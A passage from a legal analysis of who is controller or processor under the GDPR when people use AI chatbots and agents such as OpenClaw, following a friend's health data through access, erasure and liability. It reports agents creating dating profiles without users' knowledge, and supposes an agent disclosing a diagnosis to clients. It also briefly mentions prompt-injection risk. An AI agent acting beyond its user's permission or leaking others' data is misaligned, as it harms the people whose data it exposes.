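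Breaking the rules does not by itself make the worker a controller. According to the EDPB's guidelines, employees who process data within an organisation generally act as part of it. IMY takes the same view of an outside consultant who works under a public authority's direction and in systems the authority controls. The worker at the general practice presumably wanted to finish the practice's work, so the purpose was still the practice's, though the means were forbidden. The Court of Justice has also held that a company can be fined for infringements by anyone who acts in the course of its business and on its behalf (*Deutsche Wohnen*, C-807/21, 2023), and that it cannot avoid paying compensation merely by pointing out that someone under its authority failed to follow instructions (*juris*, C-741/21, 2024).

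An employee becomes a controller by using the data for his own purposes. In 2019 the authority in Baden-Württemberg fined a police officer 1,400 euros for using official databases to find the telephone number of a woman he had met and then calling her. It fined him rather than the police because he had acted for private reasons. Ben would be in the same position if he used the chatbot to turn the firm's client list into a mailing list for a business he planned to start. The household exemption would not cover him, because his purpose would be commercial.

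Cases in between are harder. Ben might keep the chat to remind himself how he solved a problem, which helps both him and the firm. Or he might repeatedly ignore an explicit ban on chatbots, and the firm could then argue that he alone chose who received its clients' data. That would be a choice about the essential means of processing, but he would still be pursuing the firm's purpose. The better view is that the firm remains the controller and can discipline him under employment law. Otherwise an employer could avoid its duties by banning chatbots on paper while leaving staff no other way to finish their work.

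The provider has a consumer contract with Ben and knows nothing of his employer, so it can hardly be following the firm's instructions as a processor. Like the provider of any consumer chatbot, it is a controller at least of what it does for its own purposes. The firm has no contract under which it could demand that the provider delete the letter.

### If the provider cannot tell whose data they are

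The firm could try to keep its clients' identities from the provider. A program on its own server might replace "Claire Moreau" with "Client 17" before any text goes to the model, then restore the name in the answer. This is pseudonymisation under the GDPR, and the Court of Justice ruled on its effect in *EDPS v SRB* (C-413/23 P) on 4 September 2025.

The case arose from the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that winds up failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should be compensated. It replaced their names with codes and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte without the key to the codes. Several people complained that the SRB had never told them that Deloitte would get their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions,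 agreed with them. The EU's General Court annulled the EDPS's decision because the EDPS had not examined whether Deloitte could identify anyone.

The Court of Justice set that judgment aside and sent the case back. It held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it. It also held that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. They may not be personal for a recipient that cannot undo the pseudonymisation and has no other means reasonably likely to identify the person, such as comparison with other information. But the duty to tell people about recipients applies when the controller collects the data, and it depends on whether the controller can identify them. The SRB could identify the authors, so it should have told them about Deloitte whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The Court was applying the data protection regulation for EU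 institutions, whose definition of personal data matches the GDPR's.

The ruling changes less for the firm than for the provider. The firm still has to tell its clients that it sends their data to the provider. If the provider cannot identify "Client 17", it may not be handling personal data. It would then be neither controller nor processor, like the services in the Spanish table that have no role. It could even train on the text without a legal basis under the GDPR, just where clients might most want protection. The Court did not decide whether the firm would still need a processing contract, but signing one would be wise because the provider might later become able to identify people.

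People can also be identified without their names. A self-employed translator who has dialysis in the mornings and lives on a particular street is easy to recognise. A large provider has other information to compare with these details, and language models are good at this kind of inference. An agent also needs the real address to send an email. If the provider runs the whole agent, it holds both the codes and the names, so the pseudonyms protect nobody from it. The ruling helps mainly when the firm keeps the calendar, the mailbox and the key to the pseudonyms itself and sends the provider only the text the model needs.

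How strict this test will be in practice is still unclear. The Commission wants to add a similar idea to the GDPR's definition of personal data, but the Council would leave the definition unchanged. The EDPB has published for public comment its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which cover the related question of when data stop being personal.

### The joint guidelines

The Commission and the EDPB are writing joint guidelines on how the AI Act and the GDPR fit together. In January 2026 the EDPB and EDPS announced them for "later this year". Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won't wait for amendments* that an EU official had said in March that the guidelines would not wait for the amendments to the AI Act, and that a draft with practical examples would go out for consultation within months. In the middle of the year the IAPP, an association of privacy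 professionals, was still saying that the first draft "could come soon" and that a final version was possible by the end of 2026.

No draft of the guidelines had appeared by the start of December. The draft may not say who controls the data in each of an agent's calls. An EDPB legal officer told an IAPP conference in Dublin that the guidelines would look at data protection in areas where the two laws overlap, such as transparency and risk assessment.

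## Agents that individuals run themselves

Ben can also have an agent without any provider. OpenClaw is an open-source program, so anyone may use and change its code, and it runs on the user's own computer. It came out in November 2025 and was formerly called ClawdBot and Moltbot, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Khaleej Times' *AI 'agent' fever comes with lurking security threats* (2026) reported that by April 2026 the project claimed more than three million users. A non-profit, the OpenClaw Foundation, develops the software, according to OpenClaw's GitHub page.

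Suppose Ben installs OpenClaw and connects it to his email, files and WhatsApp. A program called the gateway runs on his computer. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains that the gateway routes every incoming message through a language model, which can then use tools such as a browser. Unless Ben restricts this, Anna's next WhatsApp message may reach the model before he has read it or asked the agent for anything.

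On 12 February 2026 the Dutch data protection authority warned people against using OpenClaw and similar open-source agents. PPC Land's *Dutch authority flags open-source AI agents as a Trojan horse for hackers* reports that the authority saw major risks of data breaches, account takeovers and unauthorised remote access. The authority noted that users give the agent full access to their computer and programs, including email, files and online services.

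This warning is only advice for Ben, because the GDPR does not require an exempt person to keep Anna's data secure, even if he sets up his agent carelessly.

When members of the Dutch parliament asked their government about the warning, its answers, published by the Tweede Kamer (the lower house), mentioned the AI Act's rules for developers of the most capable models and the Digital Services Act's rules for very large platforms and search engines. Neither set of rules covers who has to answer Anna, and OpenClaw is neither a model nor a platform. The AI Act's definition of an AI system covers agents, but Nannini and colleagues found in April that the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specific to them.

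### Where Anna's emails go

Ben can download an open model and run it on his own computer alongside the agent. Anna's emails then reach only his computer and the services that delivered them, so the model's developer receives nothing. In *SoK*, a review of AI privacy assistants, Morel, Iwaya and Fischer-Hübner (2025) consider that people who run an assistant on their own devices are likely to be controllers, but that the household exemption can apply. Ben is the only possible controller here, and since he is exempt, nobody has duties to Anna under the GDPR for this processing.

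Lawmakers probably intended a result like this. When the European Commission proposed the 1995 directive, it gave the example of a personal electronic diary, which was unlikely to invade anyone's privacy. From this proposal and other early documents, *Who is responsible for data processing in smart homes?* by Chen, Edwards and colleagues derives three reasons for the exemption. A controller's duties would be unfair to private individuals, unnecessary because the risk is small, and invasive because people might have to show others their private notes. The first and third reasons fit Ben well. The second fits him less well, because his agent, unlike a diary, can send emails, and a stranger could trick it into forwarding its contents.

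Few people will run their agents entirely on their own hardware. OpenClaw's guide *Local models* calls a purely local set-up "the strongest privacy path", but estimates that hardware for comfortable use costs about 30,000 dollars or more. Small models on cheaper machines are easier to attack through prompt injection. The guide also advises users to keep commercial models configured as a fallback. If Ben follows that advice and his own model fails, the agent may send Anna's email to a company's servers without his noticing.

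A cheaper arrangement is to run only the agent at home and pay a developer for access to its model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The developer receives whatever text the agent is working on, including Anna's emails.

Ben can also let the agent use outside tools. According to OpenClaw's *Privacy Policy* (2026), its phone apps and browser extension send data to the gateway the user chooses, not to a central OpenClaw service. If the gateway passes the data on, the companies that receive it apply their own policies. For example, when Ben has an email from Anna read aloud, the text may go to the speech company ElevenLabs. On Android, he can let the app read his notifications, so the agent may see messages from apps he never connected to it.

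Add-ons, called skills in the project, involve more parties. Someone who writes a skill that copies emails to their own server decides what happens to those emails and is therefore a controller. That person can hardly claim the household exemption, since the emails have nothing to do with their own household.

| Set-up | Who receives Anna's emails | Who could be a controller | Who has duties under the GDPR |
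|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and model on Ben's computer | Only Ben | Ben | Nobody |
| Agent on Ben's computer, model through an API | The model's developer | Ben, and the developer at least for its own purposes | The developer |
| The same agent with many outside tools | The developer and each service the agent calls | Ben, and each company at least for its own purposes | Each company for its own part |

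In the last set-up, an organisation would have to check every service before its agent used it. Ben has no such duty, and Anna could find out where her emails went only from him or his agent's logs. The commitments that the Irish Data Protection Commission obtained in December concern agents and similar tools from large technology companies, so they may not cover a developer that receives her emails from an agent Ben runs himself.

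### A processor whose customer is exempt

Developers that sell access through an API usually offer terms, written with businesses in mind, under which they are the customer's processor. If Ben accepts these terms as a private person, the developer is a processor working for a controller to whom the GDPR does not apply.

In October 2020, the EDPB received two opposing arguments that bear on this case, during its consultation on the draft *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021). The privacy organisation noyb (2020) complained that the draft dealt with private individuals only as people whose data others process. It argued that the household exemption frees private users from a controller's duties but that they remain controllers, so they can still instruct a processor, which must still comply with the GDPR.

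Recital 18 supports noyb's position because it mentions processors as well as controllers. A processor in a household activity normally works for a private person, so if the exemption covered processors too, there would be little reason to mention them in the recital.

noyb also compared private users with companies outside the GDPR's territorial reach. The EDPB had already accepted that an EU processor working for such a company has to comply with the GDPR itself. Its guidelines on territorial scope require the processor to have a contract and to keep the data secure, for example, but not to help its customer with duties the customer does not have.

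In Ben's case, this means that much of Article 28 still binds the developer. The article requires controllers to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees, but that duty doesn't bind Ben. It also requires a contract, and noyb points out that the draft guidelines made the processor equally responsible for having one. So the developer has to offer Ben a contract, even though he has no duty to ask for one. The developer must follow his documented instructions, keep the text confidential and secure, and delete or return it when the service ends. It also needs his authorisation before it brings in another processor.

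Other parts of the article no longer make sense. The developer would normally help the customer respond to requests from people like Anna, but Ben does not have to respond. The developer would also have to warn Ben if one of his instructions broke the GDPR, but his instructions cannot easily do so because he is exempt.

Anna gains little from this beyond security for her emails. Nobody would need a legal basis for processing them or have to tell her about it, just as when a provider acts for Ben.

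Article 2(2)(c) excludes processing "by a natural person", so it is hard to read it as freeing the developer, a company, from all duties. The law firm CMS's *Data protection and Physical AI* takes a similar view of household robots, concluding that the exemption relieves the buyer of duties but not the provider. The opposing argument is that Article 2 excludes a kind of processing, whereas Article 3, on territory, treats controllers and processors separately. If the developer only carries out Ben's processing for him, the exclusion could therefore cover that processing wherever it happens.

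The opposing view is that the developer is a controller. The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security's *Contribution to consultation by EDPB on the concepts of controller and processor* (2020) drew on its experience of buying cloud services for about 300,000 civil servants. It argued that a cloud provider is a joint controller with its customer unless it acts as a processor and limits itself to that role by contract. It relied on passages in the EDPB's draft about converging decisions, which can make two parties joint controllers when the processing would be impossible without both of them. Ben's agent needs the developer's model to process Anna's emails, and the developer gets the emails only because Ben connected his agent, so the same reasoning applies to them.

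However, it fits almost every cloud service. The ministry did not want this result for organisations, because customers with little bargaining power would lose the rights that Article 28 gives them against a processor. It asked the EDPB to treat consumer services separately from business services, but did not propose a role for providers that serve consumers. Ben falls between the two groups because he is a consumer using a service made for companies. Under the ministry's approach, much depends on which terms he accepted and whether the developer keeps to them. Britain's regulator would more readily treat the developer of a closed model as a joint controller.

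If the developer is a controller of Anna's emails, it has the same problem with Article 9 as the provider of a mailbox agent. Anna could demand access, but the developer might refuse. When the ministry tested cloud providers, some refused access to data about the use of their services, arguing that the data were pseudonymous or that identifying the person would take unreasonable effort. The ministry thought these arguments were often invalid, but they would be stronger against Anna, whose name appears only in the text that Ben's account has sent.

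noyb's answer fits the GDPR best as long as the developer does nothing with the emails for itself. If it keeps a copy to detect misuse, it is a controller of that copy, as with a consumer chatbot.

### Are the authors of the software controllers?

OpenClaw's developers decide how the gateway works, what it does by default and how a user connects a commercial model, but they receive very little data. OpenClaw's documentation describes a daily check for updates, which sends details such as the software version and operating system but no messages or prompts. The project collects statistics on the features people use only if they agree. Its server also briefly reads the user's IP address to limit traffic. The Foundation may therefore be a controller of a few technical details about Ben, but it receives nothing about Anna.

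But someone can be a controller without having access to the data. Chen and colleagues conclude that people who design smart home systems may well be joint controllers, since they define in technical terms how data flow. They call this schematic control and distinguish it from the operational control of the householder, who decides which functions to switch on.

Under Recital 78 of the GDPR, producers of products, services and applications "should be encouraged" to take data protection into account, so that controllers and processors can meet their obligations. Chen and colleagues infer that a producer is not necessarily a controller, because the GDPR obliges controllers to take data protection into account rather than merely encouraging them. The inference is sound, but it does not show that a producer can never be a controller.

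The *IAB Europe* ruling is the best argument for treating the Foundation as a joint controller. Like the Foundation, IAB Europe wrote technical rules and had no direct access to the data, but it was still a joint controller. The Foundation's non-profit status would not protect it either, since IAB Europe is an association. The Foundation's choices about whether the software passes messages to the model automatically, or asks before it sends an email, also affect Anna more than anything Ben types.

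Still, the comparison is weak for software that the Foundation only publishes. IAB Europe wrote its rules for an industry whose interests it represents, and it could exclude members that broke them. The Foundation cannot stop Ben from using or rewriting the code, and it does not know what he uses the agent for. It presumably wants many people to use its software, but it has no evident purpose that requires anyone to read Anna's emails. In this respect, OpenClaw resembles a file format or an email program more than IAB Europe's system of consent records.

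The comparison becomes stronger if the authors also run a service that the data pass through. According to RapidDev's *Is OpenClaw HIPAA compliant?*, the Foundation operates ClawRouter, which handles users' prompts and has no published privacy policy. If Ben sends prompts through it, the Foundation is at least a processor, and it is a controller if it uses them for its own purposes. These roles would come from running the service, so volunteers who contributed code to OpenClaw would not become controllers.

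Treating the agent's developers as controllers would also do little for Anna, because they do not have the emails and so could not show them to her or erase them. They could help her more through design, for instance by making the agent ask before it forwards someone else's message, or by letting Ben see which services received it. Horizon Digital Economy Research (2020) raised a similar point when it asked the EDPB how vendors of smart products should support householders who lose the exemption and have to show that they comply with the GDPR.

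### When Ben loses the exemption

The Irish Data Protection Commission's short answer in *What is the household exemption?* is that the exemption applies as long as the person does not use the data professionally or commercially or make them public. An agent can do either quickly.

Moltbook, for example, is a forum where only AI agents can post but people can read the posts. Many of these agents run on OpenClaw, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Moltbook & OpenClaw* (2026). If Ben's agent writes there about how it helped him comfort a sick friend, and the details identify Anna, an indefinite number of people can read about her illness. In a worse case, according to the AI-written summary in OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), OpenClaw created dating profiles for users, sometimes without their knowledge, and at least one fake profile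 used a real person's photographs without permission.

If Ben did not expect his agent to do this, he could again argue that he was not the controller of that step. If a provider ran the agent, the provider might still be responsible. When Ben runs the agent himself, the website is responsible for its own part, but the decision to post may have no controller other than Ben. A court would be reluctant to accept that the decision had no controller at all, since Ben chose the software, gave it his accounts and let it act without asking him.

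If Ben does bookkeeping for clients in the evenings, he has a controller's duties even though he works at home on the same computer. He needs a contract with the model's developer and has to keep the data secure. Given the Dutch warning, he could hardly claim after a breach that nobody knew the risks of giving such an agent full access to his computer.

The exemption is harder to apply when an agent contacts many strangers for a private reason. Suppose Anna can no longer climb stairs, and Ben asks his agent to find her a ground-floor flat. The agent collects the names and addresses of 300 landlords from the web and writes to each of them about her illness. A letter to one landlord would be ordinary correspondence, which the exemption covers. The 300 recipients are not an indefinite number of people, and finding a friend a flat is a personal matter.

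But the preachers in the Finnish case also left their private sphere when they approached strangers, although their activity was organised and Ben's is not. No judgment sets a number of letters above which correspondence stops being private. The reasons behind the exemption suggest that scale should matter, because the risk to Anna is no longer small once 300 strangers know that she is ill. Such cases used to be rare because the letters took time to write, and an agent removes that limit. If the exemption did not apply, Ben would owe duties to the landlords as well as to Anna, since he would also be a controller of the list.

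Ben might also let others use his agent. OpenClaw's privacy policy allows for a gateway that someone other than the user operates. If Ben sets one up for his parents, he is probably still acting within his household. If he opens it to the forty members of his choir and their emails pass through his computer, he is providing the means for their private activities. Under recital 18, the regulation still applies to people in that role, and he may be the members' processor, with a duty to keep their mail and their friends' mail secure.

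## One person's request followed through the chain

Over coffee, Ben tells Anna that an AI system helped him answer her message about her illness, and he is surprised that she minds. Anna wants to know who has the message now and what else they hold about her, and then she wants all of it deleted.

Anna's prospects depend on which AI system Ben used. If he pasted the message into a consumer chatbot at home, she can turn to the provider. If he pasted it into the agent at the accountancy firm where he works and asked it to clear his Thursday because he was driving Anna to hospital, she can turn to the firm. If an OpenClaw agent on his own computer read the message and sent it to the company whose model it uses, she can turn only to that company, which is a controller only of the data it keeps for its own purposes, such as a copy for detecting misuse.

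### Nobody told her

Anna heard this from Ben, but the controller should have told her. When a controller gets someone's data from another source, Article 14 of the GDPR requires it to inform that person within a month, even if they haven't asked. As *Information to Be Provided Where Personal Data Have Not Been Obtained* explains, the notice must include the categories of data and their source, which a notice to Ben would not need.

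The duty to inform people also covers data that an AI system infers about them. In C-169/23, a Hungarian case about COVID-19 certificates, the Court of Justice's 2024 judgment treated data that a controller generates as data it did not collect from the person. A chatbot's guess that Anna's illness is hereditary therefore falls under Article 14. The Advocate General in that case noted that people need the information this duty provides to use their other rights.

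The chatbot's provider will rely on the exception for disproportionate effort. It has no address for Anna, and Article 11 does not require a controller to gather extra information about people just to comply with the GDPR. But recital 62 lists the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards as factors, and a message from last week is not old. The number of people is large only because the provider invites everyone to paste whatever they like. Even if the exception applies, the provider must still publish the information, and a privacy policy written only for "you", the account holder, hardly does that.

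The chatbot could easily be improved to detect when a message comes from someone else and offer Ben a short notice to forward. Ben would have no duty to forward it, but some users would choose to.

The accountancy firm can hardly claim that informing Anna would take disproportionate effort, because it can ask Ben for her address. If its agent had stored only that Ben was away on Thursday, the firm would have had very little to tell her.

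If Ben ran his own agent, neither he nor a developer that only carries out his instructions owes her a notice. If the developer keeps a copy for itself, it can make the same argument as the chatbot's provider. The argument is stronger for the developer because it receives only text from a program and never deals with Ben's conversations as such.

### Telling Anna it was Ben

Suppose Ben had kept quiet, and Anna received a notice that a company had obtained information about her health from one of its users. Article 14 requires the company to name the source, and Article 15 entitles her to any available information about it. She had told only three people about the illness, so even a vague description of the source would identify Ben. His use of a chatbot and what he writes to it, which may include that he finds her calls exhausting, are his own personal data.

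Article 14 has no general exception for the privacy of the person who passed the data on. Article 15(4) protects other people only against the handing over of a *copy*, and under recital 63 the controller may not use it to refuse all information. Member states can add exceptions. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, for example, lifts the duty to inform where a third party's overriding interests require secrecy. In 2022 Germany's Federal Court of Justice (VI ZR 14/21) had to weigh a tenant's interest in knowing who had complained to the landlord about a smell against the informant's wish for secrecy. It did not let the informant's wish prevail automatically.

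Treating Ben's name separately from the conversation resolves much of the conflict. Anna has a strong interest in knowing which friend passes on what she confides, and Ben's wish to hide that deserves little weight. His wish to keep his own worries private deserves more, and the provider could leave them out.

A request from Ben's controlling ex-partner would be harder to handle than Anna's. He could write to every chatbot provider and ask what Ben's account contains about him. Even confirming that Ben had discussed him could put Ben in danger. Article 12(6) lets a controller ask for proof of identity if it has reasonable doubts, but the ex-partner may be who he says he is. The provider would have to weigh the risk to Ben while knowing very little about him, and it should at least ask Ben for his view.

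This causes the firm little difficulty. Ben used the firm's agent to rearrange its appointments, so the firm can tell Anna that it got the message from him.

### Finding her in the system

Anna asks the chatbot's provider for a copy of her data. The provider has a month to answer, and can take two more if the request is complex. It will probably reply that it cannot identify her, because it files chats under Ben's account. Under Article 11(2), a controller that can show it cannot identify the person does not have to give access or erase anything, unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible.

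Anna can do that. She still has the original message on her phone, so she can give the provider its exact wording, its date and, if Ben agrees, his account's email address. A provider that already scans chats for misuse would struggle to argue that it cannot search for one paragraph. Article 11 fits a security log, which the provider can keep without knowing who Anna is, better than it fits a stored memory such as "Ben's friend Anna is seriously ill". The memory is meant to distinguish her from Ben's other friends, though the provider still does not need to know which Anna she is.

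Anna would be entitled to her message and to anything about her in the reply or the memory. In *Nowak* (C-434/16, 2017), the Court held that an examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data, so Ben's remarks about Anna are probably her personal data as well as his. The provider would have to make its redactions in those remarks.

Anna can also ask who received her data from the message. In C-154/21, a man asked the Austrian postal service who had received his data, and it did not name the specific recipients. The Court of Justice decided in 2023 that a controller must name them, unless it cannot identify them or the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. In Anna's case, the recipients could include the company that runs the model or the booking service that received details of what she can no longer eat.

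Anna should ask for access before erasure, or in the same letter. Reed Smith (2026) reports that the Administrative Court of Düsseldorf held in January that a controller may not erase data while an access request is unanswered, because it needs the data to answer. This could conflict with Ben's own right to erasure. If he is embarrassed and deletes the chat the same evening, the Düsseldorf reasoning would require the provider to keep data he wants erased. The sensible compromise would be to keep only Anna's data until the provider has answered her, but no court appears to have considered this.

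The firm can search more easily because it knows who pasted the message and roughly when. Article 28 also requires its processor to help it answer the request. If the firm replaced names with codes before sending text to the provider, it still holds the key linking them. When Ben runs his own agent, the quickest way for Anna to see the data is for him to show her the logs on his laptop, but he can refuse.

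### Getting it deleted

Anna's strongest ground for erasure is that the processing was unlawful from the start, since neither the provider nor the firm has an obvious exception under Article 9 for her health data. She can also object under Article 21 if the controller relies on legitimate interests. The right to erasure does not apply where the controller needs the data for purposes such as legal claims or freedom of expression.

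In the chatbot version, Anna can demand that the provider delete her message from the chat, its logs and the data it has set aside for training, but she cannot make Ben delete the same message from his phone. The distinction makes sense because Ben is keeping a message from a friend, while the provider holds material that it may reuse.

Once the developer has trained a model on the message, there is no obvious way to remove one person's contribution, according to ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*. Whether the law requires removal depends on whether anyone could still obtain Anna's data from the model. She can more realistically expect the developer to leave the message out of future training and stop the chatbot from repeating it.

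When the firm erases Anna's data, Article 19 requires it to tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and to name those recipients if Anna asks. If the agent's provider keeps a copy for its own purposes, Anna may need to write to the provider separately. A developer that processes text for Ben's private agent has to follow Ben's instructions, so he can have the data deleted even where Anna's request might fail.

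### An arrangement with millions of users

If the provider is a joint controller with either Ben or the firm, the two must have an arrangement under Article 26 that settles who informs Anna and who answers her requests, although she can still go to either of them. They must also make the "essence" of the arrangement available to the people affected.

The firm and the provider can sign a document. A consumer service cannot negotiate with every user, but it can publish one arrangement in its terms. Facebook did this for fan pages after the 2018 ruling, in standard terms that gave it most of the duties. The German directory anwalt.de does the same for lawyers with profiles on it. According to PPC Land (2026), the Baden-Württemberg authority regards the site as sole controller of its general operation and as joint controller with each lawyer for functions such as messaging. Once a client's message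 reaches the lawyer and the two begin to discuss the case, the lawyer is the sole controller.

This model doesn't suit Ben well. A lawyer has duties of his own to allocate, but Ben is exempt, so a clause making him responsible for informing Anna would give him a duty he doesn't have. An honest arrangement would have the provider take on every duty. The clause could apply to users who are not exempt, such as the parish volunteer with a public website, but the provider usually can't tell which users are exempt. It would have to write terms for both groups and make the user's duties depend on a legal test that most users have never heard of.

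A pending case, C-287/26, concerns how Anna would find out about any such arrangement. A German association of debt collectors sued a lawyer in Duisburg because, on 18 March 2025, his anwalt.de profile did not include the essence of his arrangement with the site or show where to find it. The lawyer argued that supplying the essence on request is enough. The Higher Regional Court of Düsseldorf asked the Court of Justice whether joint controllers must publish it on the website or on another page that the website clearly links to. The Official Journal published the question on 27 July, according to MLex's *German court refers joint data controllers’ transparency question to ECJ* (2026). PPC Land expected an answer no earlier than spring 2027.

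Article 26 of the GDPR requires joint controllers to make the essence of their arrangement available to the people whose data they process, but it doesn't specify when or how. North Rhine-Westphalia's data protection authority and three others in Germany consider disclosure on request sufficient, and the EDPB's guidelines leave the method to the controllers. Another German authority argues that the duty doesn't depend on a request, because other articles of the GDPR use the words "on request" where lawmakers wanted that limit.

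The North Rhine-Westphalian authority adds that people are protected anyway, because Articles 13 and 14 already make controllers identify themselves. That works for visitors to a lawyer's profile but much less well for Anna. The provider may not have to notify her individually under Article 14 if doing so would take disproportionate effort, and she cannot request a document from a company she has never heard of. Publishing it would help her a little more, at least once she knew which chatbot Ben had used. But the question referred concerns people who open a website, which Anna did not do.

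### Who pays the €2,000

Now suppose the agent at the office cancels Ben's Thursday meetings and tells all the clients why, including Anna's name and diagnosis. One client runs the language school where Anna teaches, and he withdraws a course he had offered her. She loses €1,400 in fees, and a court values her distress at €600.

Anna has to prove this damage. In *Brillen Rottler GmbH & Co. KG v TC* (2026), the Court of Justice confirmed that even a breach of the right of access can give rise to compensation. According to the Court's press release, however, claimants must show that they actually suffered damage, and they get nothing if their own conduct was its determining cause. Confiding in a friend does not count as such conduct. The amount is realistic, since PPC Land lists German awards of €1,500, €3,000 and €5,000 to people whom Meta had tracked on other companies' websites.

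Under Article 82(4), each controller or processor involved in the same processing and responsible for the damage owes Anna the full €2,000, and Article 82(5) lets the one that pays recover the others' shares. The GDPR sets no percentages, so those in the table are invented. In the last three rows, the accident happens at Ben's home instead. In two of them, a fault in the chatbot shows Ben's chat to strangers, and in the last, his own agent forwards Anna's message to the wrong person.

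| What happened | Whom Anna can claim from under the GDPR | Who bears the loss in the end |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 60% responsible, provider 40% | Either, for €2,000 | Firm €1,200, provider €800 |
| The same, but the firm has no money | The provider, for €2,000 | Provider €2,000 |
| Provider was a processor, kept to its own duties and followed the firm's instructions | The firm, for €2,000 | Firm €2,000 |
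| Chatbot provider 75% responsible, user 25%, and the user is a bookkeeper working for clients | Either, for €2,000 | Provider €1,500, user €500 |
| The same, but the user is Ben at home | The provider, for €2,000 | Provider €2,000 |
| Ben's own agent, and the developer only followed instructions | Nobody | Anna, unless other laws help her |

The row with Ben at home is open to dispute. The provider could argue that Article 82(4) makes a company answer only for other responsible controllers, which Ben is not in law, and that it therefore owes only the €1,500 it caused. Anna would then bear €500 that she could have recovered if Ben had been a bookkeeper. The wording of Article 82(2) favours Anna, because it makes a controller liable for the damage caused by processing that infringes the GDPR, and the leak caused the whole €2,000, whoever else made it possible. But the provider cannot recover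 €500 from Ben under Article 82(5), because he did not infringe the GDPR.

The AI company might bring a contract claim against Ben, since its terms probably make him promise that he had all the permissions he needed. If Ben is a consumer, he could argue that this clause is unfair. Anna might still sue Ben under national law, for instance for breach of confidence, but few people would sue a friend over €500.

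Few people would sue a technology company over €2,000 either, so another pending case matters. MLex's *Profit-making model for mass GDPR claims lands at EU's top court* (2026) reports that the regional court in Leipzig has asked the Court of Justice whether a commercial claims company may pool people's claims and sue in its own name (C-323/26). The company, Protectra, represents more than 50 customers of a business hit by a cyberattack. A mailbox agent that leaked Ben's correspondence could easily harm that many people.

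Fines go to the state, so Anna gains nothing directly from them, but a regulator can act on her complaint, which costs her nothing. The GDPR has two ceilings, each a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher:

| Breach | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| No arrangement between joint controllers (Article 26), no processing contract (Article 28), poor security (Article 32), breach of Article 11 | €10 million or 2% |
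| No legal basis (Article 6), no exception for health data (Article 9), failure to inform, give access or erase (Articles 14, 15 and 17), ignoring a regulator's order | €20 million or 4% |

For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fines are €400 million and €800 million. For the accountancy firm they are €10 million and €20 million, far more than it earns, but fines must be proportionate. Ben faces no such fine as long as he is exempt.

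### What the proposed amendments would change

The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, but they are not yet law. The Council of the EU has agreed its position, but the European Parliament will probably not settle its own until February 2027, according to Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. In early October the camps in the Parliament were still far from agreement, according to Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. The institutions will negotiate after the Parliament settles its position, so the current GDPR applies to Anna's requests.

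The change that would affect Anna most concerns training. The proposal's new article on AI, 88c in the Commission's version and 88bis in the Council's, would let companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, points out that many companies already do this, but that the practice is legally disputed. Under the new article, it would be harder for Anna to argue that training on her message lacked a legal basis. noyb's *AI* (2026) objects that the rule would cover people who, like Anna, were never customers of an AI company. It also reports that the Council's text merely refers to the existing right to object under Article 21.

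noyb is a campaign group and takes the text at its worst when it writes that nearly anything would be allowed "in the context of AI". A company would still have duties under Articles 14, 15 and 17, so Anna could still ask for access.

The Commission also wants an additional exception in Article 9 for health and other sensitive data in AI development and operation. Under its proposal, companies would have to try to avoid collecting such data and remove any they find or, if removal would take disproportionate effort, keep it out of the system's answers. White reports that the Council's position also allows training on sensitive data under new safeguards. Under such a rule, a provider could keep training on chats even if some mentioned illnesses like Anna's, as long as it made a serious effort to filter those details out. It is less clear whether the rule would cover Ben pasting her message,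 because the chatbot would be using her diagnosis to write his reply, not just failing to filter it out.

Another part of the Commission's proposal would let controllers refuse access requests that people make for purposes other than protecting their data. If Anna wanted the chat logs mainly as evidence for her claim against the firm, the firm might refuse. *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (Turki, 2026) describes a European Trade Union Institute study that predicts the proposal will weaken employees' data rights. Turki also notes that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work. The Parliament may resist, since a joint draft report from two of its committees in June largely keeps the existing safeguards for people's rights, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

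If the Commission's proposed change to the definition of personal data had been kept, a provider that could not identify Anna might have had no duties to her at all, and Article 11 would not have been relevant. In March, the *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed the removal of that change. The Council of the EU has instead worked on rules for pseudonymised data. A June draft of its *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) includes a paragraph on what happens when such data pass to someone who can identify the person, as an agent's provider often could.

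The Commission's amendments would give a provider a better answer to Anna's objection that it had no right to her message. They would not make her more likely to learn that the provider has it, because they leave Articles 14, 26 and 82 unchanged.
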